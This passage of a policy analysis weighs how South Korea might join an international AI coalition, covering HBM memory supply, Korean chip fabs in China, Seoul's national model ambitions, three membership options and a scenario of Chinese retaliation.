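- Samsung's site in Xi'an could not, because of its location.

Washington assessed the risk from South Korean fabs in China by site and by owner, and did not demote South Korea for having them. A coalition could do the same. The exception also covered controlled model weights, so the US government was willing in principle to let Korean companies receive some of its most sensitive AI technology. But it did not require American developers to share their weights, and it gave allies no say in the rules.

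Ranking allies in public did diplomatic harm. CSIS (2025) compares the system to a train on which middle-tier countries could upgrade to business class but never to first. Israel and Singapore were in the middle tier, and eleven months later both were founding signatories of Pax Silica. A country's rank therefore depended heavily on what Washington wanted from the group.

Seoul had no part in creating or withdrawing the rule. If a coalition wants South Korea to accept lasting losses, such as smaller fabs in China, it will need to offer something in return that no single government can cancel so easily.

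### What Seoul wants in return

South Korea wants accelerators and has been successful at acquiring them. It had about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100s at the end of 2023, according to a Yonhap report cited by Fortune (2025). Deals made around the Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025 will give the country more than 300,000 high-performance GPUs, according to MLex. In 2026 President Lee Jae-myung held an AI summit in San Francisco. Ramage's *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation* describes the summit as organised around HBM and large data centres.

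Nvidia and SK Group announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion. Cherney and Yang report that SK Telecom plans a 2-gigawatt data centre, due online in 2027, that would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems and SK hynix's HBM4. That is at least a third of the five to six gigawatts that Leicht's entire project would need. If the companies carry out these plans, a promise of more accelerators will be a weak incentive for Seoul to join, and a guarantee that Washington will not interrupt deliveries would be a stronger one.

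South Korea also wants its own AI models. Its AI Action Plan contains 99 action items and aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee. In June 2025 the government announced a contest to build an "independent" foundation model, which SemiAnalysis likens to a national tournament. Five teams began with government support, and periodic reviews eliminate some of them. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the contest after finding that its model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

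The Diplomat (2025) sets out one Korean argument for this programme, which is that a foreign model cannot absorb Korean society's context and values, and that powerful states could use AI to dominate other countries' data and industries. On this view, South Korea should build its own systems and offer them to countries in the Middle East and South-East Asia that distrust both superpowers. That ambition conflicts with Forethought's proposed ban on frontier training outside the joint project. The ban might not affect today's Korean models, which are smaller than frontier models, but it would limit what the programme could build later.

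A coalition could avoid the conflict by letting members train national models below an agreed size and adapt the joint model for their own use. CNAS gives the commercial example of Reflection AI, an American start-up that is working with the Korean retailer Shinsegae on a large data centre and on models customised for the Korean language, with support from a US export programme.

South Korea also wants to depend less on memory. Chips made up 43.8% of its exports in June 2026, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help*, and Seoul does not control their price. Teo's *South Korea's chip cluster strategy to stay ahead in AI race* (2026) reports that the planned cluster in the south-west is meant to include chip design and data centres as well as fabs. SemiAnalysis warns that these national ambitions may not suit Samsung's and SK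 hynix's shareholders. A coalition that negotiated only with the government could therefore agree to terms the companies do not want.

The companies' requests are more practical. CNAS recommends stable tariffs, faster export licensing for priority projects and reliable visas for Korean staff. Washington could grant all three without admitting South Korea to a coalition.

### Three forms of membership

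| | Full membership | Supplier partnership | Conditional membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority HBM | Treaty duty | Contracts backed by Seoul | Treaty duty |
| Export controls | Decided jointly | US law, with Korean enforcement | Decided jointly, with limits on China capacity |
| Model secrets | Shared | Use of finished models only | Shared after Korea meets the conditions |
| Vote | Yes | Consultation | Yes, after Korea meets the conditions |

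Full membership gives Seoul the strongest reason to accept losses, because Seoul would have helped choose the policy that caused them. It also carries the greatest security risk. It makes most sense if the project already distributes its model weights and votes among several countries, because admitting South Korea would then add another risk of a kind the project already takes.

A supplier partnership gives the coalition memory chips while avoiding most of the danger to model secrets. However, the coalition may neglect South Korea's interests once it has the chips. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but had no say in its decisions and were denied the bomb after the war. A Korean government would therefore want a written guarantee that it can use the models, with memory deliveries tied to continued access.

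Conditional membership would require South Korea to reduce its chipmaking capacity in China before joining. ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) asks for less. It wants Seoul to diversify its sources of raw materials and selectively restrict technology exports to China to remain a trusted partner. The German Marshall Fund's *South Korea as a Case Study in US Techno-Economic Statecraft* reported that US–Korean working groups were already coordinating a long-term exit from the fabs in China. It concluded that unilateral American measures can work when they overcome partners' complacency.

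The commentator James Jungbok Lee comes close to the opposite conclusion. Lee argues that American chip strategy cannot succeed unless Washington takes Korean companies' commercial interests into account, because it depends on their investment and cooperation. Solidigm's withdrawal from New York on 3 December 2026, the day after Lee's article appeared, gives the argument some support.

Lee's argument shows that Washington may lose optional investments when it gives nothing in return, but not that the companies would stop cooperating. They have obeyed the HBM ban, accepted annual licences and kept building in Indiana and Texas. In *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, lambheart reaches a similar view and recommends incentives and predictable rules over pressure, because South Korea hedges between the United States and China.

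A condition based on Wuxi's share of production would be much less disruptive than one based on closing lines, because it would not remove memory from a tight market. If Wuxi now makes 35% of SK hynix's DRAM and stayed the same size while the company doubled its capacity as planned, its share would fall to about 17%. SK hynix could still lose as many chips if Wuxi closed, but as a larger company it would be better able to bear the loss.

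### If Beijing threatens Xi'an and Wuxi

Suppose the coalition asks South Korea for three million stacks of HBM over six months, the rate Leicht's project would need. In the same week, Beijing threatens to close the Xi'an and Wuxi fabs if Seoul agrees.

At $600 each, the stacks are worth $1.8 billion, and Samsung and SK hynix could sell them to other buyers. Wuxi's output over the same six months is worth roughly $28–38 billion. Closing both fabs would remove about a tenth of the world's DRAM and 12% of its NAND. That would hurt Chinese manufacturers too, so Seoul should expect smaller disruptions before a full closure.

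As a full member, Seoul would have a treaty duty to deliver and could call on the other members to share its losses. It could also have argued against the request before the coalition made it. Refusing would damage its standing on every other issue. Beijing might settle for a smaller concession, such as a Korean promise to oppose the next round of export controls.

In a supplier partnership, the coalition would contract directly with the companies, and Seoul could describe the deliveries as ordinary business. That would give Beijing a less obvious political target, but the companies would face the threat of Chinese retaliation without any promise of help. Seoul might ask Samsung, which has no DRAM fab in China, to supply most of the HBM stacks, if its HBM can be used in the accelerators.

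Conditional membership would be riskiest at the start, when South Korea had accepted limits in China but did not yet have a vote or access to the model. At that point it would have the least reason to take further losses, and Beijing would have a reason to act before the fabs became less important. A coalition could reduce this risk by protecting South Korea from the day it accepted the conditions.

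Seoul's conduct over THAAD suggests that it would deliver the HBM while giving Beijing assurances about what it would do later. The coalition would get its chips but might lose Korean support for later measures. Seoul would be less tempted to give such assurances if compensation were agreed in advance.

The amount would depend on prices. Suppose Wuxi makes 35% of SK hynix's ordinary DRAM, and the shortage raises prices by a fifth on the half of sales that contracts do not cap. The company would sell 65% of its former volume at an average price 10% higher:

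0.65 × 1.10 ≈ 0.72

SK hynix would lose about 28% of its ordinary DRAM revenue, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. Samsung would gain about $6 billion from the same price rise, before counting its losses at Xi'an. The companies would need very different amounts of help, so a fund that paid them equally would waste money.

South Korea's $350 billion investment pledge to the United States is one possible source of money. Seoul need not pay out more than $20 billion of it in any year, as CNAS notes. Washington could let Seoul postpone a payment during a closure, which would free cash for loans to SK hynix but would not replace the lost income. *The U.S. and Korea Should Be Bold in Their Investments* (Stangarone, 2026) proposes using part of the pledge for projects that strengthen supply chains even at some commercial risk, which could include spare memory capacity. Washington would have to agree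 not to treat such help as a subsidy, because it already cites South Korea's state-backed chip clusters in its case for new tariffs, as Yi reports.

An HBM stockpile would be cheaper than compensation. Three months of supply for Leicht's project would be 1.5 million stacks and cost about $900 million, while replacing a quarter of Wuxi's output would take at least $14 billion of ordinary DRAM. If the HBM were already stored outside Korea, the coalition would not need to make its request in the week of the threat. But the coalition would have to build the stockpile during a shortage. It would also have to use the oldest stacks first, because HBM3E does not fit accelerators designed for HBM4. Korean fabs would need separate reserves of Chinese minerals, because otherwise Beijing could slow HBM production without acting against the plants in Xi'an or Wuxi.
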